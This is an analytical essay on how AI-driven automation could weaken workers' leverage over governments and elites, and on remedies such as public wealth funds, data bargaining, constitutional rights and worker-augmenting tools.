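The union behind California's billionaire tax can plan another attempt for 2028 because its members have jobs. Their dues help pay for campaigns, and hospitals can't run without their work. If AI systems and robots took over most hospital work, the union would lose its dues and its power to strike, though its former members could still vote. Damping and correction both need a government with some reason to act for people who own little, so both would depend largely on whether votes alone gave it enough reason.

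### Why did elites share power?

Rulers need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars, and giving those people a say is one way to keep them cooperative. AI could eventually do the work, bring in the revenue and operate the weapons. Whoever controlled the state would then lose a major reason to keep sharing power.

The best-known version of the first part of this argument is in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, a 2006 book by Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. In their model, a rich elite gives up power when it fears a revolt more than it fears what poorer voters would do. Promising generous policies isn't enough, because people are organized and angry enough to revolt only occasionally, and the elite can break its promises once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise believable, because poorer people will still be voting on taxes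 even then.

In the essay *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel recounts Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that industrialization made elites less afraid of voters and more afraid of revolts. Landowners who lived off peasants' work could lose their estates to land reform, but a car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefited from educated workers, so they had less reason to oppose public schools. Revolts became more threatening because city crowds could gather quickly, mass armies put weapons in ordinary people's hands, and unrest in one place could disrupt a long supply chain.

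Garfinkel thinks automation could reverse much of this. Strikes and draft resistance would be useless, and machines might break up protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class of people living on welfare payments might demand radical redistribution. He considers a major decline in democracy more likely than not, mostly because democracy was rare for about 5,000 years and has been common for only about 200. He is less sure about the economic theory, which leaves many historical cases unexplained.

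Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply similar reasoning to public spending in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people earn them money or can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason. Some people reply that humans will always do certain jobs, such as teaching, because parents want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that somebody must also have a reason to fund the schools.

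Soldiers and police can also restrain a government. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't mistreat the families its soldiers come from without risking a coup, and that individual soldiers can refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. Weapons have changed the distribution of power before. *The Intelligence Curse* cites other researchers' example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it. Iron later armed whole armies of foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell.

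Rulers have often needed people without sharing any power with them. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers and gave them no say. After the Black Death made workers scarce in the 14th century, wages rose in England, while landowners in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants more tightly to the land. Workers have leverage only if somebody needs their work and they have some freedom to leave, organize or refuse. They could therefore lose it through a change in the law long before AI could do every job.

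### When the government pays everyone

If wages disappear, governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely on the government, rather than employers, to treat them well, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

Suppose a nurse pays $15,000 a year in tax and uses $12,000 worth of public services. If she emigrates, the government loses $3,000 a year. After automation, she pays no tax and receives $40,000 a year. The government would then save $40,000 a year if she left, so her vote may be her only remaining source of bargaining power.

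The government would also come to depend on the companies it taxed. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If five AI companies supplied half of a government's revenue in equal shares, each would supply a tenth. A competition authority that wanted to break one up would have to persuade ministers to risk that money. The tax would slow the growth of the owners' fortunes, as damping should, but it would also make antitrust harder and give politicians less reason to listen to voters.

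Most of the nurse's loss of bargaining power comes from automation, though, and would happen even if the government never taxed an AI company. Without the tax, she would have neither a wage nor a payment, and would have to rely on her savings or the owners' charity. The argument is a better objection to spending the revenue on payments than to the tax itself, because ministers can cut a payment in any year but can't so easily take back shares that people already own.

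### What oil money did to democracy

Some governments, known as rentier states, already get most of their money from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. If the argument about labor leverage is right, these states should be less democratic than similar countries without oil.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He related each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, to its fuel exports as a share of national output five years earlier, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's previous score. His estimates imply that a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose 1.5 points because of that reliance.

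Oil harmed democracy more in countries that were poorer to begin with. Ross estimates that a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by about 0.9 points if its average income were $800, but by less than 0.2 if it were $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross also found that countries were more democratic when they raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes. Differences in taxation seemed to account for about a sixth of the oil effect. But his measure combined the two kinds of tax, so we can't use it to predict whether a tax on AI companies would affect politics more like a personal income tax or more like oil revenue.

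Ross reports a more serious problem in a footnote to his article. When he compared each country only with itself at other times, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps oil states were less democratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in 2011 with data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hinder democracy. They looked separately at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that at most eight might have suffered politically from those resources.

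Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that whether oil hinders democracy depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it, and five times as often as larger producers, which earned at least $500 per person from oil. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries can't settle the question alone, because although most of them became more democratic, countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

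The change probably happened because governments took over the profits. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the money from oil in developing countries. During the 1970s, governments nationalized the industry or negotiated far better contracts. A heavy tax on AI profits would also move money from companies to the state, and the evidence from oil suggests that this could create a rentier state. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid this but would let private influence build up.

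Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Lall (2017) filled gaps in the data statistically and supported Andersen and Ross. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that researchers have mistaken the results of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbors.

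Countries whose oil is running out provide some of the most persuasive evidence, because it is hard to predict when production will peak. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries from ten years before the peak to as many as 20 years after it. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of that reflects a general trend, but after 15 years their democracy scores had risen about 9 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the trend among oil producers. For countries where production peaked after 1980, the figure was about 13 points. Government revenue fell, while pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

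Studies of taxation suggest how the effect might work. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), studied a large Congolese city where the government randomly chose which of 356 neighborhoods would receive a property tax campaign. Only 11.6 percent of owners in the chosen neighborhoods paid, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere. But residents became 5 percentage points more likely to attend the government's town hall meetings or submit evaluations of its work, an increase of 31 percent. Since so few people paid, being asked for money probably mattered more than paying it. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, found that Colombian towns provided better public services when updated land records brought in more property tax. He suggests that voters may know or care less about revenue they don't pay themselves, such as oil royalties.

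Overall, this evidence explains why dictatorships last better than it predicts that democracies will fall. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, considers it well established that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable. *The Intelligence Curse* cites 2019 research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand avoided the damage. AI is likely to become a major source of revenue first in rich countries, and many of these are established democracies, the kind of country where oil did little harm.

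AI could still be worse than oil. Drago and Laine note that oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people as soldiers, officials and police, and every government so far has needed at least some of them.

### Norway, Oman and pensioners

Norway is the usual example of a country that became rich from oil and stayed democratic. It gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and its national investment fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. When Norway discovered oil, it already had a stable democracy, working courts and little corruption among officials. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who finds it hard to say how far other countries could copy Norway.

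Norwegians also kept working. Most of their government's revenue still came from sources other than oil, much of it from taxes on their work and spending, and their unions could still strike. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can manage a large new source of income, but weak evidence that a democracy would survive if workers lost their leverage.

Dictatorships also differ in how much oil money they share. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, two political scientists who compared the countries, argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat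 of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because the government could spot a revolt early and use drones to stop it.

Retired people are a more encouraging example. They can't strike, and they receive large payments from the state, yet politicians are wary of offending them. In the 2020 US election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Since 2011, with one suspension, British governments have raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 percent.

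Pensioners, however, have allies among workers, most of whom have older relatives and expect to retire themselves. A government that canceled an election to cut pensions would face soldiers, taxpayers and train drivers who disapproved. Votes can clearly be enough when elections are secure, but we can infer little from pensioners' success about whether elections would stay secure if nobody worked.

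### Could people keep power in other ways?

As long as democracy lasts, Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier once incentives to work no longer matter. Garfinkel also expects redistribution to do less economic damage, but he thinks this gives elites more reason to get rid of elections, because voters can demand more without harming the economy. An elite facing an 80 percent tax has more to gain from a coup than one facing a 30 percent tax. These views are compatible, because less damaging redistribution helps the majority while elections are secure but gives anyone able to overturn them more reason to do so.

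Trammell and Patel also question whether people need to be useful to have power. They suggest that "real power" might come from being able to destroy things, and that AI could spread this ability widely even as it makes workers unnecessary. In their example, a worker threatens to release a virus unless rich people pay him $100,000 a year. They aren't recommending blackmail, and they hope people could have enough power to demand a say without being able to bring down the world. They argue that societies could find deliberate ways to spread power that used to come from work, just as people took up exercise when their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

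Threatening destruction is a poor substitute for striking. A strike becomes more powerful as more people support it, the strikers lose their wages, and it ends when the two sides agree. A virus gives one extremist as much power as a million moderates, and nobody can undo its release. If a million people could each release one, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one release would be almost 10 percent in the first year and 63 percent over a decade. Any government would have an excellent reason to take this power away, and most citizens would probably support it.

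Labor might also keep some of its value. Trammell and Patel accept that if a few important goods still required human work, demand for workers could soar and labor's share of income might even rise. They don't expect this to last, and they think it is hopeless to try to steer technology so that production always needs people. Albrecht and Imas give more weight to the possibility that people will keep earning a substantial income.

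But a wage doesn't guarantee leverage. If the remaining jobs were mostly in tutoring, music and personal care, a strike would disappoint customers without stopping a power plant or an army. If a few essential jobs remained, the people who did them could have enormous leverage, but they might use it mainly for themselves or overestimate it. In 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and others kept planes flying.

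Elites might share their wealth because they could easily afford to. In an economy 100 times as rich as today's, giving everyone the present average income would take 1 percent of total income. Drago and Laine agree that abundance could keep people comfortable even if they lost power, but warn that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. A country that could spend that 1 percent on weapons might be reluctant to give it away. Even if elites did share their wealth, they would keep their influence, because the people they supported would have no way to make them continue.

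### Meadows's ranking under three conditions

Whether a society can enact and maintain either damping or correction depends on how much leverage people still have from their labor. The table gives likely outcomes in a country that starts as a democracy.

| Tool | Labor leverage intact | Labor leverage shrinking | Labor leverage gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual taxes on capital | Voters can pass them, though rich opponents often win | Easier to pass early than late | The government may keep them for its own revenue |
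| Inheritance tax | Voters can pass it, but it acts slowly | May come due after its defenders have lost their leverage | Lasts only if rulers want it |
| Break-ups | Possible, but they take years | A case that starts late may finish too late | Finished ones can last; new ones need rulers who fear a company |
| Data portability | Possible without a court case | Quick to introduce, but needs continued enforcement | Lasts only while rulers enforce it |
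| Strikes and union contracts | Effective where employers can't replace strikers | Fail first in the jobs AI does best | No means of response |
| Elections | Can remove a government | Still work, with less behind them if a government refuses to leave | Depend on whether whoever controls the security forces accepts the result |
| Oversight bodies | Can compel if the law lets them | Increasingly depend on the government's goodwill | Can act only against people the rulers don't protect |

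While workers keep their leverage, a country can slow self-reinforcing advantage or strengthen correction, and each approach can help the other. Meadows's ranking is most useful during this period, because a government can compare the two by cost and delay.

The choice becomes more urgent when people's leverage is shrinking. In the capture model, institutions started with a strength of 10 percent a year against growth of 5 percent, and could reverse any excess below 1. Suppose their strength now falls by 5 percent of its value every year because employers and the state need fewer people. After about 13.5 years it equals the growth rate, and from then on the institutions can't reverse an excess of any size. Either halving growth to 2.5 percent or doubling the institutions' initial strength to 20 percent would postpone that point to year 27.

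Damping therefore gives institutions more time, which is why Meadows valued it, but time helps only if the institutions stop weakening. Suppose the strength of votes and courts stays at 3 percent a year even after strikes have lost their force. They could still reverse a small excess growing at 2.5 percent, but not one growing at 5 percent. This is a good reason to put damping first while leverage is shrinking, but only if the tax survives the decline of the unions and voters who won it. If opponents repealed the tax in year 15, the weakened institutions would again face the original 5 percent growth.

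In this model, a new inheritance tax that a family first owed in year 30 would come too late at either 5 or 2.5 percent growth. That strengthens the case for taxes that start at once and for measures that are hard to undo. Long union contracts become riskier because the union may have less leverage each time it renegotiates.

People may also fail to notice that they are about to lose their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified simulation in which AI takes over tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A government that waited for wages to fall before acting would have used up most of the period in which workers could help force a change. Leverage would probably also shrink unevenly. A film actor might lose it years before a nurse does, and nurses with rising pay might see little reason to join a campaign for actors.

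If workers were no longer needed, people outside the elite could not force the adoption of a new tool by withholding their work, taxes or military service. The tools most likely to survive would be those that suited whoever held power. A government might tax AI companies heavily and spend the money on surveillance. That would still count as damping, since it would slow the growth of private fortunes, but influence would move to the state without becoming less concentrated. Rival elites might also restrain each other. A government that feared an AI company could break it up, and one company could press for limits on another.

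Strikes would no longer work as a correction loop, and neither would boycotts by people with no money to spend. Courts, regulators and elections would keep their formal powers, but somebody would still have to carry out their decisions. Today those people are officials, police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an unlawful order. With automated forces, whether an election result was carried out might depend on whose commands the machines accepted.

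## What could give people leverage if their labor does not?

A train drivers' strike works because the trains stop. If software drove the trains, the drivers would need to control something else that companies or the government wanted. Researchers and politicians have suggested giving people shares, control over data, their own AI systems and stronger legal rights, while others would rather keep workers necessary. The leverage each idea would give people depends on what they could withhold or compel, whether they could still do so if nobody would pay for their work, and who could take that power away.

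### Owning part of the machines

A shareholder can collect dividends, sell the shares and vote on who runs the company, with or without a job. The simplest way to spread this power is to give people shares. The US government puts $1,000 into a "Trump account," which holds stock index funds, for eligible children born from 2025 to 2028. After 18 years, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 at a 5 percent annual return, or $55,500 at 25 percent. But the fund's managers, not the child, normally vote the shares. Index funds also exclude companies that stay private, where much of the new AI wealth is growing. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing private companies more heavily so that more of them sell shares to the public, or letting banks invest small savers' deposits more freely.

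Small owners can also lose what they have. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Trammell and Patel think a legal limit on spending might be necessary to stop people from using up the assets they and their heirs would live on.

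A public fund can set that limit for everyone. The table compares the groups from the earlier example, where everyone lives on income from capital, with funds that pay out a fixed percentage of their value each year.

| Owner | Yearly growth at a 5% return | Yearly growth at a 25% return |
|---|---|---|
| Top group, saving 80% of its income | 4% | 20% |
| Everyone else, saving 40% | 2% | 10% |
| Public fund paying out 5% of its value | 0% | 20% |
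| Public fund paying out 3% of its value | 2% | 22% |

At a 25 percent return, a fund that pays out 5 percent keeps pace with the top group, while ordinary savers fall behind by 10 points a year. At today's lower returns, the same fund wouldn't grow. Broad ownership through such a fund works as damping because it spreads the returns that would otherwise widen the gap. If the fund's shares carry votes, it also works as a correction loop, since whoever votes them can remove directors who act against the public's interests.

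### How Alaska and Norway protect their funds

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil and mineral revenue. In 2021, the fund held $59 billion in principal, which lawmakers couldn't touch, and $17 billion in earnings, which they could spend by simple majority, according to Alaska Public Media's *New proposal from Gov. Dunleavy would put PFD in constitution* (2021). The state constitution protects the principal, but only an ordinary law sets the dividend formula. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of the payment, and the state supreme court upheld the veto. The legislature has chosen the amount every year since, although the formula remains law, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska House debates constitutional amendment guaranteeing Permanent Fund dividend payment* (2024). Lawmakers stopped following the formula while the constitutional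 protection held, which is good evidence that entrenchment matters, because both rules apply to the same fund and the same voters.

Alaskans who want a bigger dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund can withhold only their votes, and they compete with everyone who wants the money spent on something else. The fund's yearly withdrawal, a percentage of its market value (POMV), supplies a projected 59 percent of the state's unrestricted general budget, according to the Alaska Legislature's *The Impact of Constitutionalizing the POMV and Capping the Draw*. Wyoming's fund of about $12 billion has never paid a dividend, and the state avoids Alaska's annual fights over the dividend, according to Commonwealth North, an Alaskan policy forum.

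Protecting the dividend as firmly as the principal would be difficult. A new formula needs 21 votes in the Alaska House, 11 in the Senate and the governor's support. A constitutional amendment needs 27 votes in the House, 14 in the Senate and then a majority of voters (Juneau Empire, *Alaska House considers constitutional guarantee for Permanent Fund dividend*). The House rejected one such amendment. *Alaska House makes the right decision on constitutionally guaranteed PFD*, an opinion piece in the Juneau Empire, supported the rejection, arguing that the dividend shouldn't rank above schools, ports and public safety. The governor proposed another amendment in January 2026 (Alaska Legislature, *SJR 23*, 2026). It would cap withdrawals at 5 percent of the fund's average value and pay out half of the withdrawn money as dividends without a yearly vote (summary by BillTrack50, 2026).

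Norway's fund has weaker formal protection but has faced less trouble. Its central bank invests the money under rules from the finance ministry, and parliament decides how much to withdraw. Since 2001, the main parties have agreed to spend only the fund's expected real return over time, which they first estimated at 4 percent and, since 2017, at 3 percent. A parliamentary majority could abandon this guideline at any time. Governments have mostly kept to it, though they spent more during the pandemic in 2020, as the guideline allows. Norwegians receive no individual payment from the fund, so politicians can't win votes by promising a bigger one.

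Neither fund gives citizens much control over companies. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and is not allowed to hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any company. In November 2025, it voted against Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, worth up to about $1 trillion, but shareholders approved the package with more than three-quarters of the votes cast.

### Public stakes in AI companies

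Several 2026 proposals would give Americans a stake in AI. In April, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund in the policy paper behind its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes a passage in which the fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, but the passage doesn't mention votes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that by July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5 percent of the company and hoped other AI companies would do the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

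Senator Bernie Sanders' June bill would go much further, taking half the stock of every large AI company in a one-time tax, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5 percent dividend from a $7 trillion fund would come to a little over $1,000 per person a year. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In an Associated Press interview that Newsday (2026) republished, Sanders said that people like Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman might give the government 5 percent of profits to "buy off the public."

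With a dividend but no votes, people would be in the same position as Alaskans, who can defend their payment only at elections. Votes would give the public a way to compel companies that doesn't depend on anyone's job, but the commission would cast them. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. If courts treated this commission the same way, the president could come to control half the votes in every large American AI company, so the bill would reduce private concentration by creating a larger public one.

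Half the stock might also bring much less than half the votes. At Anthropic, a single founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything, so half of the remaining stock would carry about 25 percent. Sanders would address this partly by giving the government equal representation on each company's board, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The government is already the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, with about 10 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, but the newsletter *Wind of change* notes that this stake is passive and comes with no board seats.

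Government ownership could also weaken regulation. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who argues that a government can't stay neutral toward a company it owns, taxes, buys from and investigates. If safety officials delayed a model and the delay cut a $1 trillion company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion with a 5 percent stake and $50 billion with a 50 percent stake. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want government stakes as insurance against regulation. The conflict would be smaller if the fund and the regulator answered to different people and the fund's income didn't pay for the regulator.

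A deeper objection is that owning capital now may not give people control of the capital that matters later. The essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution, yet lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Factories and railways grew much faster than farmland, and most of the gains went to new companies that the aristocrats didn't own. Many of those companies needed little outside money after their first few years, so landowners couldn't easily buy in later. If AI systems start the next generation of companies, a fund of today's shares could become irrelevant in the same way.

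The essay predicts wealth without dominance, which is consistent with its readers' reply that many aristocrats' heirs are still rich. Part of the problem has a legal solution, because Sanders's tax would also apply to any new AI company once its yearly AI sales reached $200 million, and the public would acquire half of each one too. That rule would work only while companies obeyed it and didn't move abroad or split into smaller firms.

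### Bargaining over data

AI companies need information as well as chips, and people produce information even when nobody pays them to. Each person's data is worth little alone, because a company can do without it. Suppose the archives of 1,000 newspapers add $1 billion to a model's value, but losing any one archive would reduce that value by only $10,000. If each newspaper negotiates separately, it can demand at most $10,000, for a total of $10 million. If they negotiate together, they can threaten to withhold all the archives and demand up to $1 billion.

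Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose organizing this threat. Journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users would place their data with intermediaries they trust. The intermediaries would negotiate with AI companies over payment, reports on how the companies use the data, and what they may build with it. Without an intermediary, information is either private and of little use to anyone else, or public and free to whoever has the most money and chips to exploit it. An intermediary could instead release it gradually and with conditions.

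The main legal obstacle to collective bargaining over data is antitrust law. Competitors who jointly set a price usually break it, and the exemption for American unions doesn't generally cover freelancers or separate businesses. Vincent and colleagues want the FTC and the Department of Justice to issue guidance or "safe harbor" rules confirming that groups bargaining over data are legal. They acknowledge in a footnote that such groups could become harmful cartels. Their plan also needs better ways to estimate how much value data adds to a model, so that groups can judge the offers they receive.

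Data bargaining also works only if companies can't get the information without negotiating. It is too late to withhold much existing text, because companies have already collected it and a boycott can't remove what a trained model has learned. Authors have had more success in court than by withholding their work. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. It had to destroy the pirated files but not its models. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so other companies could avoid similar payments by buying one copy of each book.

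Companies can also generate their own training data. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a model's answers, so the model can learn from its own correct attempts. Researchers led by Ilia Shumailov found in 2024 that models deteriorate if each generation trains only on the output of the last. But a group led by Matthias Gerstgrasser found that this doesn't happen if the training data also includes the original human data. A data boycott therefore probably can't make models worse, though it can stop them from learning about new events.

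People have the most bargaining power when their information is new, hard to simulate and easy to keep private, as it can be for patients with a rare disease. Vincent and colleagues point out that auditors need test material a model has never seen, so a group that kept some of its information private could help expose the model's faults. Neither advantage depends on having a job, but both would shrink if robots and sensors collected the same information directly. A legislature could remove much of what remained by letting companies train on data without permission, as Japan largely did for copyrighted works in 2018.

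Data strikes are also slower and easier to break than train strikes. The existing model keeps working, and a company can offer individuals a free service to leave the group. Vincent and colleagues consider bargaining more promising than regulation because AI companies can use their political influence to resist new laws. But their plan still depends on regulators to permit the groups and on courts to enforce the contracts.

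### AI for citizens, unions and regulators

AI could speed up correction. Drago and Laine imagine AI auditors that inspect confidential records without revealing them, systems that trace which companies lobbied for which changes to a bill, and "digital advocates" that tell policymakers what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues were the first to suggest such advocates. A union could use similar tools to read contracts, and a tax office could use them to value fortunes every month instead of every few years.

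Some tests are encouraging. In 2018, Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks trained a model to predict which American facilities would fail water pollution inspections. They calculated that sending inspectors to the riskiest sites could detect more than seven times as many violations. When they kept each state's inspection budget unchanged and gave every facility some chance of a visit, the projected number still doubled. These projections were based on past records, and polluters might behave differently if they learned how the model worked.

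AI can also help large groups decide what to ask for. In a 2024 study, researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model write statements of common ground for small groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the AI had fairly weak competition.

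Faster analysis removes only part of the delay. The Google search case took 62 months from filing to final judgment, including 35 before the trial began. If AI had cut the wait for trial to 12 months and nothing else had changed, the case would have taken 39 months. By the delay limit, correction could then have worked against an advantage growing by up to 31 percent a year, instead of 19 percent. Shortening the delay much further would require judges and legislators to decide faster too. Drago and Laine call for this because they fear that a president's staff with advanced AI could act before courts or Congress responded.

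Companies will use AI too, and the richest can buy the best systems. If a regulator uses AI to make requests faster, a company's lawyers could respond with ten times as many documents and objections, leaving the delay unchanged. In a footnote, Drago and Laine argue that having the better system matters a great deal in races, such as trading shares or making a discovery first, but less when success depends on having a particular piece of information. On that reasoning, a regulator should rely on its legal right to see a company's records, because a mediocre model with access to the accounts may outperform an excellent one without it.

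Groups can also share the cost of advanced AI. Drago and Laine mention reports that OpenAI planned to charge up to $20,000 a month for its most advanced systems, which few individuals could afford. Split among SAG-AFTRA's roughly 160,000 members, one subscription at that price would cost each member $1.50 a year. Even small dues might be hard to collect after mass unemployment, but the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

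Control over an AI system matters more than its price. A union that uses an AI company's model while negotiating with that company has to trust the company not to read its plans, raise the price or cut off access. Running an open-weight model on the union's own computers would remove most of these risks, though the model would be somewhat less capable. Even then, AI would only help the union use its existing powers faster and with better information. It could find the weakest clause in an employer's contract, but it couldn't make a strike hurt an employer who no longer needed the strikers.

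### Rights that don't depend on usefulness

People keep their constitutional rights even if no one needs their labor. Drago and Laine suggest requiring governments to meet everyone's basic needs if AI replaces most work. South Africa, where unemployment has been very high for decades, included rights to housing and health care in its 1996 constitution. In 2000, its Constitutional Court ruled for Irene Grootboom and several hundred other homeless people, finding that the government's housing program neglected those in desperate need, but Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008. In 2002, the court ordered the government to provide a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and the government gradually complied.

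The second case had a national campaign behind it, with protests, volunteers and allies in the unions. A court can compel a government only if officials carry out its orders, and a campaign makes refusing politically riskier. People without jobs can still organize one. But a government that doesn't need their work and has automated police could ignore them more easily, so a legal right might last longer than people's ability to enforce it.

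Citizens' assemblies can make decisions that are harder to influence with money. Organizers choose members by lottery, give them time to hear from experts, and ask them for recommendations. Donors have no campaign to pay for and don't know in advance whom to lobby. In the capture model, using assemblies would lower *k*, the sensitivity of institutions to a group's influence. But whoever chooses the question and the experts still has considerable power.

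Existing citizens' assemblies mostly advise. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion in 2017, and the following year 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter," then rejected some and weakened others. The assembly's members could do little more than rate the government's response, which they gave an average score of 3.3 out of 10. Members would have more leverage if they controlled something valuable, such as how a public fund votes its shares in AI companies. A president couldn't appoint them, and a new group could replace them before companies had much time to win them over.

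Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would divide authority more broadly. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and compare the actors across five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. Each actor would check the others, as the branches and levels of a federal government do. They claim that these AI systems now shape decisions in ways that lawmakers overlook when they regulate AI as a product, but they don't claim that the systems are persons.

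The five kinds of power are a useful checklist because a policy can reduce one and leave another intact. A wealth tax, for example, could reduce an AI company's economic power while its chatbot continued to shape what a billion people believed. But checks and balances need actors that are independent and able to resist. A company's AI model won't check the company that trains it, and treating the model as a separate actor might help the company escape responsibility for what the model does. After full automation, people would have little economic or physical power, so their place in the system would depend on other actors respecting the law. The framework also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy.

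### Keeping people necessary

Drago and Laine doubt that legal rights and good institutions would last if nobody with power needed people, so they want inventors to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Their examples include tools that leave a person in charge of a team of AI systems, augmented reality, brain-computer interfaces that don't require surgery, and models that a small business can train on its own local knowledge. As long as companies earned more with people than without them, workers could still strike and governments would have a reason to pay for schools.

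Drago and Laine admit that this wouldn't last forever. Such tools could also increase inequality, since they might help the most talented people most. In the longer run, they hope everyone will have an AI agent that earns money using its owner's taste and judgment. Once agents no longer needed that judgment, the owner's income would depend on the law that made the agent their property, and the problems of ownership would return.

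Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to keep labor permanently scarce. They argue that if it is possible to build machines that replace people, rising wages will eventually make replacing workers profitable. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 a year to do a job that a worker does for $50,000. No company would buy it. But if wages grew by 2 percent a year, the worker's wage would reach the machine's price in 35 years. If AI pushed wage growth to 10 percent, that would take just over seven years, and less if the machine's price fell, as it probably would. Keeping workers scarce would raise their wages, and so increase the reward for replacing them.

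The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Drago and Laine want to extend the period in which people are needed, not make it permanent. In the earlier capture model, institutions that lost 5 percent of their strength each year failed after about 13.5 years. If better tools for workers cut that loss to 2.5 percent a year, the institutions would last about 27 years, as they would if society halved the growth of the advantage. Drago and Laine want people to use the extra time to acquire property and strengthen democratic institutions.

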